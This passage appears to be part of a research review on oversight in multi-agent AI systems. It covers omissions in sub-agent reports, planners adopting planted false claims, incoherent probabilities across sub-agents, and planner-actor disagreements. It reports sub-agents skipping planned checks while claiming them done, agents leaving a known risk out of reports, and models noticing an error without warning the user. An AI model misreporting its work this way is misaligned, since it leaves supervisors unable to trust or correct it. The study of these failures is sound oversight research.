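Two of Xu and colleagues' cases differ greatly in importance, although the report reader scored zero on both. In the first, an agent working on pytest, a testing tool, temporarily removed its changes to see how the original code behaved, but the command failed before any test ran. The agent restored its changes, repeated the comparison successfully and reported only the final results. For most purposes, leaving out the failed command is good editing, since a supervisor who knew about it would probably do nothing differently.

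The second agent was fixing Django, a framework for building websites, and noticed a risk in its own fix. On sites with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then used another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The reports left this out. A supervisor who knew might have asked for another change before accepting the fix. Ao and colleagues' theory implies this difference, because under it a distorted belief does harm only if it changes what the reader does.

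To test this more widely, Xu and colleagues had a model act as supervisor and write the agent's next instruction from the reports alone, from the reports plus a fact they had left out, and from the reports plus a fact they already contained. The last was a control, because any added sentence might change the wording of an instruction. Across 284 comparisons from 72 tasks, the instruction changed 71.8% of the time with the missing fact and 52.5% with the repeated one. Averaged by task, the difference was 18.9 points, with an interval from 10.2 to 28.0.

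Omitted facts seem to affect what a supervisor asks for next, but the evidence is far from showing that they lead to worse decisions. The supervisor wrote only one instruction per version, and models vary their output anyway, which may be why a fact it already had "changed" the instruction more than half the time. A changed instruction also doesn't necessarily address the new fact, and only one of the seven that the researchers read closely did so explicitly. They then let agents continue the work in 14 pairs of runs. The agent with the informed instruction did better in four pairs and worse in none. This suggests that including omitted facts helps, but the sample is too small to rely on.

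Evidence from the broader sample is mixed on whether agents at least leave out the less useful facts. Two models labelled 200 questions by whether the answer would help a supervisor, and no people checked the labels. The gap was 36.1 points among questions both models labelled relevant and about 50 points among those labelled irrelevant, which suggests some sensible selection by the agents. But when Xu and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble the full set of questions, one model's labels no longer showed this pattern.

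### A planned check that never happened

An omission becomes more serious when the report presents the step the agent had planned in place of what it did. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a research system where a planner delegates web searches to a search agent, which makes its own plan for each search. GPA, short for Goal-Plan-Action, is a set of language-model judges that check records of an agent's work for errors, and some of those records came from this system.

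The instructions for a judge that checks whether agents followed their plans describe a "Sub-agent Plan Abandonment Pattern", in which a sub-agent plans to verify its result, obtains some initial data, then goes straight to its final answer and claims to have done the verification. Another judge's instructions treat a skipped check as a moderate fault, or a severe one if the agent claims to have done it. This ranking makes sense for a planner, which can still request a check that the answer doesn't mention but has no reason to request one that the sub-agent falsely claims to have done.

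The evidence for the pattern is thin. Both warnings come from instructions that an optimisation program had rewritten, and Jia and colleagues don't say how often the pattern occurred. According to the description, the sub-agent makes the claim to cover up the violation, but a record of tool calls can't establish that motive. Human annotators found firmer evidence that agents skip planned steps. In one of their examples, the search agent gave its final answer without checking all the pages listed in its plan. In half of the records from this system, they found 281 errors, of which 65 were departures from a plan. They rated 52 of those 65 (80%) as high-impact, compared with 46% of all errors. But the count includes planners as well as sub-agents, and doesn't separate steps that an agent only skipped from those it skipped but claimed to have done.

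If reports do tend to describe what was planned instead of what was done, planners will have trouble noticing, because a sub-agent's plan comes largely from the planner's own assignment. Suppose the planner asks a sub-agent to check a shop's map listing and website and then to phone. The sub-agent finds the listing and stops, but reports, "Checked the listing and website and phoned; the shop is open." Because this matches the assignment, the planner sees no sign that the sub-agent skipped the website and the call.

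### From people to planners

The gap that Xu and colleagues measured applies fairly directly to planners in one respect, because the readers in their experiment were models. Those readers also had only text to work from, as a planner usually does. A planner with an opaque sub-agent can't look at the changed code or scroll back through the terminal, as a developer can. In the experiment, readers scored more than 20 points higher with the terminal display than with the reports.

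The percentages probably don't transfer to a planner and its sub-agents. The agents in that study wrote each report as the latest in a series and could expect the reader to have seen the earlier ones. The 23.9% for the latest report may therefore not be the relevant score, even though a planner normally receives only the sub-agent's final message. A sub-agent with one short assignment has less to cover and can fit it in one message. The planner can also specify the format in advance.

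*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests what happens to a restriction, such as a required approval, when one agent passes work to another. When the next agent received the restriction directly, an auditing model found no loss in 120 cases. When a summary turned the approval into something for a later agent to consider, the auditor found losses in 28.3% of cases. The experimenters chose the rewording, so the result shows that such a summary can lose a restriction, not how often agents write one. "Consider whether the change needs approval" is about as long as "the change needs approval", but it doesn't require a planner to stop.

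*Handoff Debt* (2026) examines whether a second coding agent can finish an interrupted task, which is a better test of harm than a changed instruction. Compact notes sometimes kept the general account but lost the exact test command or warning that the next edit depended on. In one task, the second agent succeeded with the raw record and failed with every kind of note. In another, it succeeded only with structured notes, which recorded the bug, the relevant test and what remained uncertain in the first agent's partial fix. These are single cases and some may be luck, but they suggest that the raw record isn't always the best thing to hand over.

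A planner's designer can also have something other than the sub-agent write the report, which a person reading a chat message usually can't do. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates sub-agents on demand, a separate summariser compares the sub-agent's trace with the original task and lists what the sub-agent completed and what remains. This should reveal that a phone call never took place, provided the summariser reads carefully. The summariser is less likely to pick out a fact whose importance only the planner could recognise. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* recommends storing the raw record separately, so that whoever writes each new summary can consult it. The record then takes up storage but no room in the planner's context.

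*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) notes that a receiving model may repeat a finished operation even when the message correctly records it as finished. A developer who finds a planner repeating work should therefore check the message before rewriting the sub-agent's instructions, because the sub-agent may have already reported the work as done.

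## Whether planners believe false sub-agent reports

A planner that can't see the execution log can only compare a sub-agent's report with what it already knows. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well planners do this by giving them sub-agent reports that each contained one planted falsehood. (A different team, also cited as Yang and colleagues, found false or unsupported claims in over a third of coding agents' reports without planting any.) On average, the planners repeated 40.1% of the false claims that replaced true ones. Even on documents they could describe correctly unaided, they repeated 26.8%.

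### One false claim in five sentences

The planner was given three document titles and asked to summarise the documents. It could call a sub-agent for each document and get back a five-sentence summary, but not the source text. According to the tool description given to the planner, the sub-agent's "intermediate work is not visible to you". During the test, the software answered each call with a stored summary instead of having a sub-agent read the document, so every planner received the same text. GPT-5.6 Terra had drafted the summaries and the researchers had checked them.

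Each summary had a correct version and two false ones. One false version replaced a main claim with a false one, and the other kept every original claim and added a false one. For example, one summary covered *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. In the first false version, the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention. The second adds that the paper shows the Transformer is good at summarising documents.

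The 45 documents were 15 well-known papers, 15 nineteenth-century novels and 15 papers published after every model's training data ended. The 14 models handled 22,680 requests in all. A judge model decided whether the planner's final summary contained the false claim. It agreed with the human majority in 94.4% of 126 test cases. In another 29 cases, the three human annotators all gave different labels, so short summaries are sometimes ambiguous.

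### Adoption and override

The adoption rate is the share of false claims that end up in the planner's answer:

adoption rate = answers that use the planted content / answers given after a tool returned that content

The override rate is the same fraction, calculated only over items the model gets right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

Planners delegate partly to get information they don't have, so a high adoption rate isn't necessarily a fault. If a sub-agent misdescribes a paper published last month, even an ideal planner may repeat the mistake. Only the override rate can show overreliance, because it covers cases where the planner could give the right answer but replaced it with a wrong one.

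Even then, dropping a right answer can be reasonable. Suppose a claim has two possible versions, the planner alone picks the right one 70% of the time, the sub-agent is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the sub-agent is right 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05), or 89%, of the time, so the planner should accept its report. If the planner alone were right 99% of the time, it should keep its own answer, which would be correct in 84% of disagreements. The override rate includes both kinds of case. The planners in this experiment also had no way to know how often the reports were wrong, and every report was wrong in the runs with false claims.

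### Sub-agents compared with search and code

Yang and colleagues ran similar tests with two other tools. For web search, they rewrote the results for 418 factual questions to support a plausible wrong answer. For code, they changed the number a program printed by a factor of up to two and sometimes also reversed its sign.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
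| Sub-agent, claim replaced | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Web search, plausible wrong answer | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Code, moderately wrong number | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate for sub-agents is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 14.9% to 40.7%, because it is calculated from only about 13 of the 45 documents per model. Models gave the true claim without help in just 28.8% of cases. Planners adopted 27.3% of added claims, a lower rate than for replaced claims. Adoption also varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B adopted 22.5% of the replaced claims, while the smaller Gemma-4-12B adopted 61.4%. The two Qwen3 models adopted fewer claims when they reasoned before answering, but their override rates rose slightly.

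Planners don't necessarily trust sub-agents less than web search. A search question has one answer, so a planner that doubts the result has to give another answer or none. A planner writing a summary can simply leave a claim out, and often does so even when the claim is true. Yang and colleagues give figures for this on six of the models:

| Documents | True claims kept | False replacements kept |
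|---|---|---|
| Well-known papers | 77.2% | 25.8% |
| Novels | 60.0% | 33.0% |
| New papers | 67.2% | 58.2% |
| All | 68.1% | 39.0% |

For well-known papers, the planners kept true claims three times as often as false ones. For new papers the two rates were close, so the planners barely distinguished true claims from false. A low adoption rate for false claims can overstate how well a planner detects them, because the planner may also drop many true claims. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest adoption rate of the six planners, but it kept only 52.3% of the true claims. GPT-5.4-mini kept slightly more false claims (23.9%) but also kept 65.8% of the true ones, so it distinguished the two better.

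Across all 14 models, the override rate was also highest for new papers, at 49.4%, compared with 18.8% for well-known ones. No model had seen the new papers in training, so the models' correct unaided answers about them were probably guesses from the titles. Dropping a guess is sensible when a sub-agent that has supposedly read the paper contradicts it. The 18.8% rate for well-known papers is therefore better evidence of overreliance than the overall 26.8%.

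### When the false claim decides the answer

In a second sub-agent test, the planner couldn't leave the false claim out. Seven planner models answered 60 multiple-choice questions about long stories, using a sub-agent's reports of eight to ten sentences. With correct reports, they scored 99.2%. Yang and colleagues then replaced the sentence that decided the answer with one that supported a wrong option. The planners chose that option 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%.

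The override rate again overstates the fault. Without reports, the models averaged 40.3% on questions with four options. A model that knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would average 40%, so the models may have guessed many of the answers they got right. The 94.7% figure is more informative because it shows how completely a planner can depend on one sentence.

Errors from different tools can also combine. In another test, six planner models had to find a literary fact, look up a matching value in a table and use it in a calculation. With correct results from the sub-agent and the code tool, they solved 98.8% of 54 such problems. When both tools returned false results, accuracy fell to 26.2%. The planners adopted 49.1% of the false facts and 55.0% of the false calculations. If adopting one error were independent of adopting the other, they would have avoided both in 23% of problems,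 close to the measured accuracy. With web search in place of the sub-agent, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 19.8%.

### Noticing an error and passing it on

Some models used a result even after identifying it as wrong. Yang and colleagues read the final reasoning of six models in runs where the models had adopted a false search result or number. Only the two Qwen3 models provided their full reasoning. In the code test, the smaller one's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and the correct value in 73.0%, compared with 96.0% and 64.2% for the larger one. The smaller model never warned the user in its final answer, and the larger one did in only 12 of 173 runs.

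Warnings were rare. Across all 14 models, they appeared in 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search result or number, and most of those came from one model, Muse Glimmer. Without Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%. If a sub-agent raises a doubt in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer, a planner that trusts the sub-agent would receive the wrong number without a warning.

The instructions, which in the code test were to use the tool to solve the problem, may explain part of this. When Yang and colleagues put the same false numbers in the prompt and gave the model no tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to under 4%. With sub-agent summaries, planners adopted a similar share of the false claims whatever the source: 39.0% when the summaries came from a sub-agent, 36.7% when they came from a user, and 37.4% when they appeared as background text.

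Yang and colleagues didn't analyse the reasoning in the sub-agent test, so it's unclear how often planners notice false claims in reports. False claims should be harder to notice than wrong numbers, because a model can redo a calculation but can't check a claim against a document it doesn't have.

Expressing doubt may not help a planner much. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave search agents misleading pages and found that Qwen2.5-7B often sounded less certain but still followed the false evidence. More hedging at the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. On one set of questions, the model scored 44.8 with correct search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were accurate, it scored 39.1. These were mostly small, older models, but the results suggest that a doubtful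 planner needs another source of evidence more than it needs cautious wording.

### Prompts that ask for scepticism

Yang and colleagues tested only three remedies with sub-agents, all of them additions to the planner's instructions. "Compare" was an instruction to check each summary's central claim against the planner's own knowledge and the task. "Verify" was an instruction to launch a different follow-up check if a report conflicted with what the planner knew. "Disclose" was an instruction to describe any conflict to the user and explain which claim the planner used. The table gives averages for six models.

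| Instruction | True claims kept | False claims kept | Well-known papers, false | Novels, false | New papers, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 39.0% | 25.8% | 33.0% | 58.2% |
| Compare | 63.7% | 29.3% | 21.8% | 11.4% | 54.1% |
| Verify | 69.9% | 35.2% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 58.3% |
| Disclose | 66.4% | 38.0% | 26.4% | 32.1% | 55.4% |

Compare removed the most false claims but also some true ones. For novels, the share of true claims kept fell from 60.0% to 49.5%. If repeating a false claim is as bad as losing a true one, Compare helps only when more than about 31% of claims are false. If repeating a false claim is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 8%.

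Verify's effect depended on the planner model. GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer adopted far fewer false claims with the instruction (18.5 and 14.9 points fewer in the paired comparison), but the other four models adopted 2.4 points more on average, and Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 42.2% to 49.1%. GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer also account for most of Compare's effect. Disclose made no reliable difference on average, and Muse Glimmer adopted more false claims with it. Yang and colleagues recommend Verify as the better balance because it lowered average adoption of false claims without losing true ones. That average is misleading for any one planner, so a developer should test these instructions on the model that will use them.

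Verify was also never tested fairly with sub-agents, because a second call about the same document returned exactly the same text, however the planner worded it. Any benefit therefore had to come from what the planner already knew. This fits the results for new papers, where Verify had no effect. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit with search, where rejecting a bad result helped only when the model had a good answer to fall back on. A real follow-up check could do better, as could a test the planner writes before delegating.

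### Labels, training and steering

Yang and colleagues tested other remedies only with web search or code, not with sub-agents. They added a source or a reliability rating to the false search results and told six models to take it into account. Without labels, the models adopted 75.4% of the wrong answers. Naming a source lowered this to between 71.1% for X and 72.4% for Wikipedia. A "low" reliability label lowered it to 70.3%, while a "high" one left it at 74.9%. When the models weren't told to consider the labels, the labels had no reliable effect. Yang and colleagues labelled only false results, so the experiment doesn't measure how much correct information a "low" label would cause a planner to reject.

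Labelling a sub-agent also requires knowing how reliable it is. A record of its past answers may be more useful than its credentials. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that in debates between small models, a stated track record changed answers more than professional status did. Showing the name of the underlying model can do harm. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that planners acted on a risky sub-agent's answer in an average of 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent contradicted it. Hiding the names helped most consistently, while certifying them as genuine increased harm.

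Training models to resist false results gave small or uneven gains. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 258 successful search trajectories, 64 of which showed Qwen3-30B resisting a false result. Adoption of false results fell by 4.5 points for Qwen3-30B but rose by 9.7 for GPT-OSS-20B and by 4.4 for Gemma-4-31B, though the Gemma increase is uncertain. All three models also scored lower when given correct results. Sixty-four examples are too few to rule out adding false responses to HTAA's training data, but the results suggest that one model's examples of resistance may not teach another model to resist.

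Training on pairs of responses, which taught the model to prefer resisting a false result over adopting it, lowered adoption by 1.1 to 4.8 points. Only the largest drop was clearly more than chance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made no clear difference to any of the three models.

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. In the code test, a simple classifier could use that activity to detect almost perfectly whether a number the model had accepted was correct. Yang and colleagues then pushed the activity in the direction associated with false numbers, hoping to make the model more suspicious. A light push reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. A strong push cut adoption to 3%, but it also cut accuracy from 100% to 10% when the results given to the model were correct. The other two models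 gained little or no accuracy from any push in that direction. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer using a commercial model doesn't have.

### Strong planners with weaker sub-agents

Yang and colleagues planted every error, so their results show how planners respond to false reports but not how often planners receive them. Real errors may also be easier or harder to spot than planted ones. Most of the 14 models are small or low-cost. The researchers tested four larger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, but only on 90 search questions. These models adopted 48.9% to 59.3% of the wrong answers and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%.

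A more capable planner may not be more sceptical. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small models a separate prediction program as a tool. The models' agreement with the program rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion. In Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool.

The best evidence on strong planners with sub-agents comes from *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), which placed false records beside genuine ones in a collection of files and asked coding agents questions about invented facts. The false records had warning signs that a careful reader could catch. In Claude Code, Opus 5 accepted the false version in 1 of 180 cases when it read the files itself, but in 75 when it delegated the reading to the weaker Haiku 4.5. In Codex, with a different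 kind of false record, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the false version in 0 cases when it read the files itself and in 44 when it delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra. When the sub-agent was the same model as the planner, the counts were 0 and 1.

Delegation alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, which came partly from what the weaker sub-agents left out. Haiku's reports mentioned the main warning sign in only 96 of the 180 cases. Opus accepted the false version in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where the report omitted the warning. Opus also couldn't check the records itself, because Wang and Mannby had removed its file tools in the delegated runs. Planners in ordinary use often can check, but even strong ones can miss false records when they read them. GPT-5.6 Sol read the files itself and still accepted the false version in 172 of 180 cases with another kind of false record.

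In a simulated version, five models had to answer from a single worker's report. When the worker had accepted a falsehood, the models repeated it in 751 of 757 cases. When they also had the original source, they made no errors in 780 cases. The facts were invented, so models given only the report had nothing to compare it with. The first result therefore shows that they adopted false reports, but not that they trusted them over conflicting information. A more sceptical model could at best have declined to answer.

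Wang and Mannby also tested simple defences in a real coding agent. Without a defence, the planner accepted the false version in 15 of 40 cases. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and telling the planner that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. These defences had a much larger effect than Yang and colleagues' prompts, probably because the genuine record was still in the files and a planner that doubted the report could send its sub-agent back to check. With only 40 cases per defence, the difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance.

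## Sub-agent answers that are each reasonable but contradict one another

In the experiments with planted falsehoods, each error was in a single report, and a planner with the source could have found it there. A contradiction between reports is harder to locate. Kotawala (May 2026) measured how large such contradictions become when a system splits one question among several sub-agents and collects a probability from each.

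### Three answers that add up to 1.3

Suppose a planner wants to know whether a small shop is trading normally, temporarily closed or permanently closed. Exactly one of these must be true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The planner asks a different sub-agent for the probability of each, and the answers are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Each answer is believable by itself, but together they add up to 1.3.

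A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests models using Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a certain profit by betting against them. If 0.5 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 when the shop is trading normally, and the other two tickets are priced the same way, a planner that believes its sub-agents will pay 1.30 for all three. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the planner loses 0.30 whatever has happened to the shop. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

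### Measuring the contradiction

Kotawala measures incoherence as the distance from the answers *p*₁ to *p*_m to the nearest coherent set *r*₁ to *r*_m:

ε* = min_r √( Σ (*p*_i − *r*_i)² )

The method first makes each sub-agent's own answers coherent, so any remaining distance comes from contradictions between sub-agents. For exclusive outcomes, subtracting the same amount from every answer usually gives the nearest coherent set. In the shop example, the excess is 0.3, so subtracting 0.1 from each answer gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The distance is √(3 × 0.1²), or about 0.173.

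This distance limits the certain loss. At one unit per ticket, the loss on exclusive outcomes is |Σ*p*_i − 1|, since an opponent can take the other side of the bets if the total is below 1. The coherent answers total 1, so the loss also equals |Σ(*p*_i − *r*_i)|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of *m* numbers is never more than √*m* times the square root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

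certain loss ≤ √*m* · ε*

In the example, the bound is √3 × 0.173 = 0.30, which exactly equals the planner's loss because all three answers moved by the same amount. When they move by different amounts, the bound is higher than the loss. A similar argument applies to other logical links, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

Planners rarely buy tickets, but they can take the same loss in ordinary decisions. Suppose preparing for an outcome costs 0.35 and saves 1 if that outcome occurs. All three answers are above 0.35, so the planner prepares for every outcome, spending 1.05 to save 1. If the answers were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it would prepare only for the first outcome and expect to gain 0.05. If preparing cost 0.6, the planner would do nothing with either set of answers, so the contradiction would cause no loss.

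### How large the contradictions are

Kotawala's main experiment used 469 sets of linked questions, most from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) and the rest from the prediction market Polymarket. Four inexpensive models answered every question, and software made each model's answers coherent. The software then combined answers from different models by picking one model at random for each question, and did this four times per set. Of the combined answers about mutually exclusive outcomes, 94% were incoherent.

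That percentage counts any gap, however small, and probabilities from different models seldom add up to exactly 1, so the size of the gap matters more. The average ε* for exclusive outcomes was 0.118. With four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the share of incoherent sets was slightly higher at 97.8%, but the average ε* fell to 0.072. About a quarter of those sets still had an ε* above 0.10.

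Mixing different models explains only part of this. When Kotawala used four runs of the same model, the average was still 0.058. Andrews and Sarkar found that models contradict themselves across separate sessions. They asked 15 models about a stock's next daily return, with each question covering one range of returns or a combination of ranges. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, so its contradictions weren't mainly due to random variation.

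### Random, planned and blind assignments

Random assignment represents delegation poorly, because a real planner chooses its sub-agents and tells them something about the task. Kotawala therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5 act as planner for 20 sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. The planner chose a model for each outcome and wrote the context that model would see. Two other versions of the experiment kept the planner's choices of model but replaced the context it had written.

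| Version | Who chose the sub-agents | What each sub-agent saw | Average ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | chance | its own question | 0.231 |
| Planned | the planner | its own question and the planner's context | 0.113 |
| Blind | the planner | its own question | 0.519 |
| Informed | the planner | all the outcomes, the rule that they total 1, and the other sub-agents' blind answers | 0.298 |

The paper describes these as the 20 sets with the highest ε*, but the planner experiment contained only 20 sets, so they were not selected for difficulty.

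The planner's version was more coherent than random assignment on 15 of the 20 sets, but it changed both the choice of models and the context, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The blind version seems to isolate the effect of context, since it removes only that, and the average ε* rises from 0.113 to 0.519. However, the blind average is suspiciously high, because the randomly assigned sub-agents also saw only their own questions and averaged 0.231. Kotawala also tested a longer list of 100 sets with random assignment, and only four had an ε* above 0.519.

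The gap between the blind version and random assignment remains unexplained, and Kotawala acknowledges not having isolated the causes. Kotawala offers two explanations. The first is that the blind version removes the planner's context, but random assignment also lacked that context, so this can't explain why the blind version did worse. The second is that the blind runs repeat one assignment, so variation between runs doesn't average out as it does over random assignments. That would make the average less precise, but it wouldn't by itself double it. The obvious remaining difference is the planner's choice of models. The planner gave half the outcomes to GPT-5.4 mini, but that model's answers in the list of 100 average about 0.4, much like the other models' answers.

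Comparing the blind and informed versions is fairer because they share the same assignments and sampling rounds. The extra information in the informed version lowered ε* on 16 sets and raised it on three. That information included both the rule and the other sub-agents' answers, so either could have caused the changes.

### Showing sub-agents the alternatives

A sub-agent that sees only one outcome has to guess the alternatives. In the worst of the 100 random-assignment cases, four sub-agents each estimated the probability that a different sector would produce the largest American AI start-up IPO of 2026. They answered 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50, although the probabilities should sum to at most 1. The total exceeded 1 in nearly 90% of cases.

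Kotawala tried several remedies on the same 100 sets, with a slightly different group of models.

| Method | Average ε* | Sub-agent calls per outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Own question only | 0.235 | 1 |
| List of all the outcomes | 0.090 | 1 |
| List and a reminder that they total 1 | 0.081 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner, free to ask again | 0.009 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 as planner, free to ask again | 0 | 7.0 |

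Listing the outcomes produced most of the improvement, and the further gain from the reminder could be chance. Any planner could easily apply this fix, since it wrote the list itself. But with both the list and the reminder, 18 sets became less coherent, mostly political and economic questions on which the separate answers had already totalled about 1.

GPT-5.5 removed all the contradictions, but it submitted the final numbers itself, so it could have made them total 1 by simple arithmetic without finding out which sub-agent was wrong.

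When each sub-agent in 30 of the sets searched the web first, the average ε* rose from 0.260 to 0.283, so the extra evidence didn't help. For the world's population in mid-2027, every search returned United Nations estimates of about 8.1 to 8.2 billion, but each sub-agent gave its own range a probability of roughly 0.7, for a total of 2.22. The sub-agents had much the same facts, but none had information about where the other ranges began.

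The most direct remedy is to give the whole question to one model. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. They also found that adding a note that the user felt optimistic about the stock, or had a gut feeling of around 70%, made the separate answers much less coherent. A planner may cause the same problem by passing its own guesses to its sub-agents.

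### Adjusting the answers together

Kotawala's own remedy replaces the sub-agents' answers with the nearest coherent set, which is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the shop example, without changing the sub-agents. This takes about a millisecond and no further model calls. The idea is older than language models. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues used it in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* to combine forecasts from human experts. In one of their examples, three experts each give coherent answers to two of three questions. But averaging their answers gives a 10% chance of one event and a 20% chance of that event happening together with another, which is impossible.

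If the rule linking the answers is correct, the adjustment reduces their total squared error by at least ε*², whichever outcome occurs. The error falls from 0.57 to 0.54 if the shop is trading normally, and from 0.77 to 0.74 if it has closed for a while. Both reductions are 0.03, which is 0.173². The benefit in Kotawala's data was also small. For exclusive outcomes with known results, the average squared error per question fell from 0.186 to 0.182.

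The planner can also reach a total of 1 by dividing every answer by the total, which would give about 0.385, 0.308 and 0.308. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) compares this method with subtracting equal amounts. Each method follows from a different definition of "nearest". If several sub-agents answer the same full set of questions and the planner averages their answers, subtraction gives the same result whether the planner adjusts before or after averaging, but with division the results can differ.

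The distinction also weakens Kotawala's estimate of the loss from incoherence. Across 1,770 bets with known results, the adjustment raised the average logarithmic payoff by 0.115, equivalent to about 12% more money per bet. The gain was largest for mutually exclusive outcomes. But the unadjusted bettor divided the stake in proportion to the answers, which for these outcomes is the same as dividing each answer by the total. This part of the comparison is therefore between two ways of removing the contradiction and doesn't measure the loss from leaving it in. Under two other betting rules, the gain was only 0.006, which could be chance.

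The adjustment also needs someone to specify how the answers constrain one another. This is easy when the planner divides a list of outcomes and asks for numbers, but much harder when one sub-agent writes that a shop "appears open" and another mentions, in a report about the street, that the premises look empty. Kotawala leaves finding such links in ordinary text to future work.

### Coherent answers can still be wrong

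Coherence only means that the answers fit together. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can construct a Dutch book against those forecasts, however foolish they are. Among the 15 models they tested, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate, but greater accuracy doesn't follow mathematically from coherence.

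Adjusting the answers can make correct ones wrong. Suppose the best probabilities for the shop, given all the evidence, are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the second and third sub-agents were exactly right and only the first was wrong. The method doesn't identify which sub-agent caused the excess, so it changes all three answers, to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total squared error falls, as the guarantee requires, but two correct answers are now wrong and the least likely outcome still looks the most likely.

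The rule may also be wrong. If the shop has moved to another street, none of the three outcomes is true, and good sub-agents might answer 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The low total is a useful sign that the planner's list is incomplete. Forcing the total up to 1 adds 0.2 to each answer and gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same result as before.

In Ao and colleagues' terms, the adjusted answers are a garbling of the originals. A planner that receives only 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can't determine whether the original answers added up to 1, more than 1 or less than 1. It should therefore keep the original answers, or at least ε*. Kotawala suggests that a system could decline to act, or pass the case on, when ε* is above a threshold. For the shop, a total of 1.3 or 0.4 would be a good reason to phone again.

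## Planner and actor disagreeing about the same facts: the ConPAct study

The sub-agents in Kotawala's experiments contradicted one another because each saw only its own question. A planner and a sub-agent can also contradict each other about a fact that both can see. In September 2026, Li and colleagues studied this with puzzles and games in which both models look at the same board. When a program pointed out the models' contradictions for them to discuss before moving, they usually succeeded more often. It is unclear whether agreement itself caused the improvement, because looking at the board again probably also made their readings more accurate.

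### One board, two forms

The study follows a design that *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described for long tasks. The planner looks at the board and writes a short-term sub-goal. The sub-agent, called the actor, sees the same board, chooses one move at a time and returns control when it finishes or gets stuck. Most of the analysis uses 200 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle where boxes are pushed onto targets, and 150 levels of MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava. Each pair of models attempted every level eight times.

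To find out how each model reads the board, Li and colleagues had it fill in a short form, called a state assertion, alongside its sub-goal or move. The Sokoban form has four fields:

- the number of boxes;
- the number of targets;
- the number of boxes already on targets;
- what lies directly above, right of, below and left of the player.

The MiniGrid form counts keys and locked, closed and open doors, and names what is in the cell ahead. Each model fills in its form without seeing the other's. A program compares the two before the actor's move takes effect, so both describe the same board. For each handoff from planner to actor,

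*d* = 1 if *v*_plan[*f*] ≠ *v*_act[*f*] for any field *f*, and 0 otherwise

where *v*[*f*] is a model's answer in field *f*. The mismatch rate is the average of *d* over all handoffs. The comparison needs no answer key, but it can't tell which model is wrong.

Sokoban players can push boxes but not pull them, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The actor that jammed its puzzle after misreading a box's position was pursuing its assigned sub-goal, so checking whether it obeyed would not have caught the error. The form could miss the error too, because it has no field for a box's position. The misreading would appear there only while the player stood next to the box, or next to where the actor thought it was.

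The comparison did work in another recorded case. The planner told the actor to move left and then up, so that it would stand immediately to the left of a box. Their forms differed on the player's surroundings:

| Position | Planner's form | Actor's form |
|---|---|---|
| Above the player | box | floor |
| Right of the player | floor | wall |

The planner was right. Without any correction, the actor moved up "to get a better view" and pushed the box against the wall.

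### How common is the mismatch?

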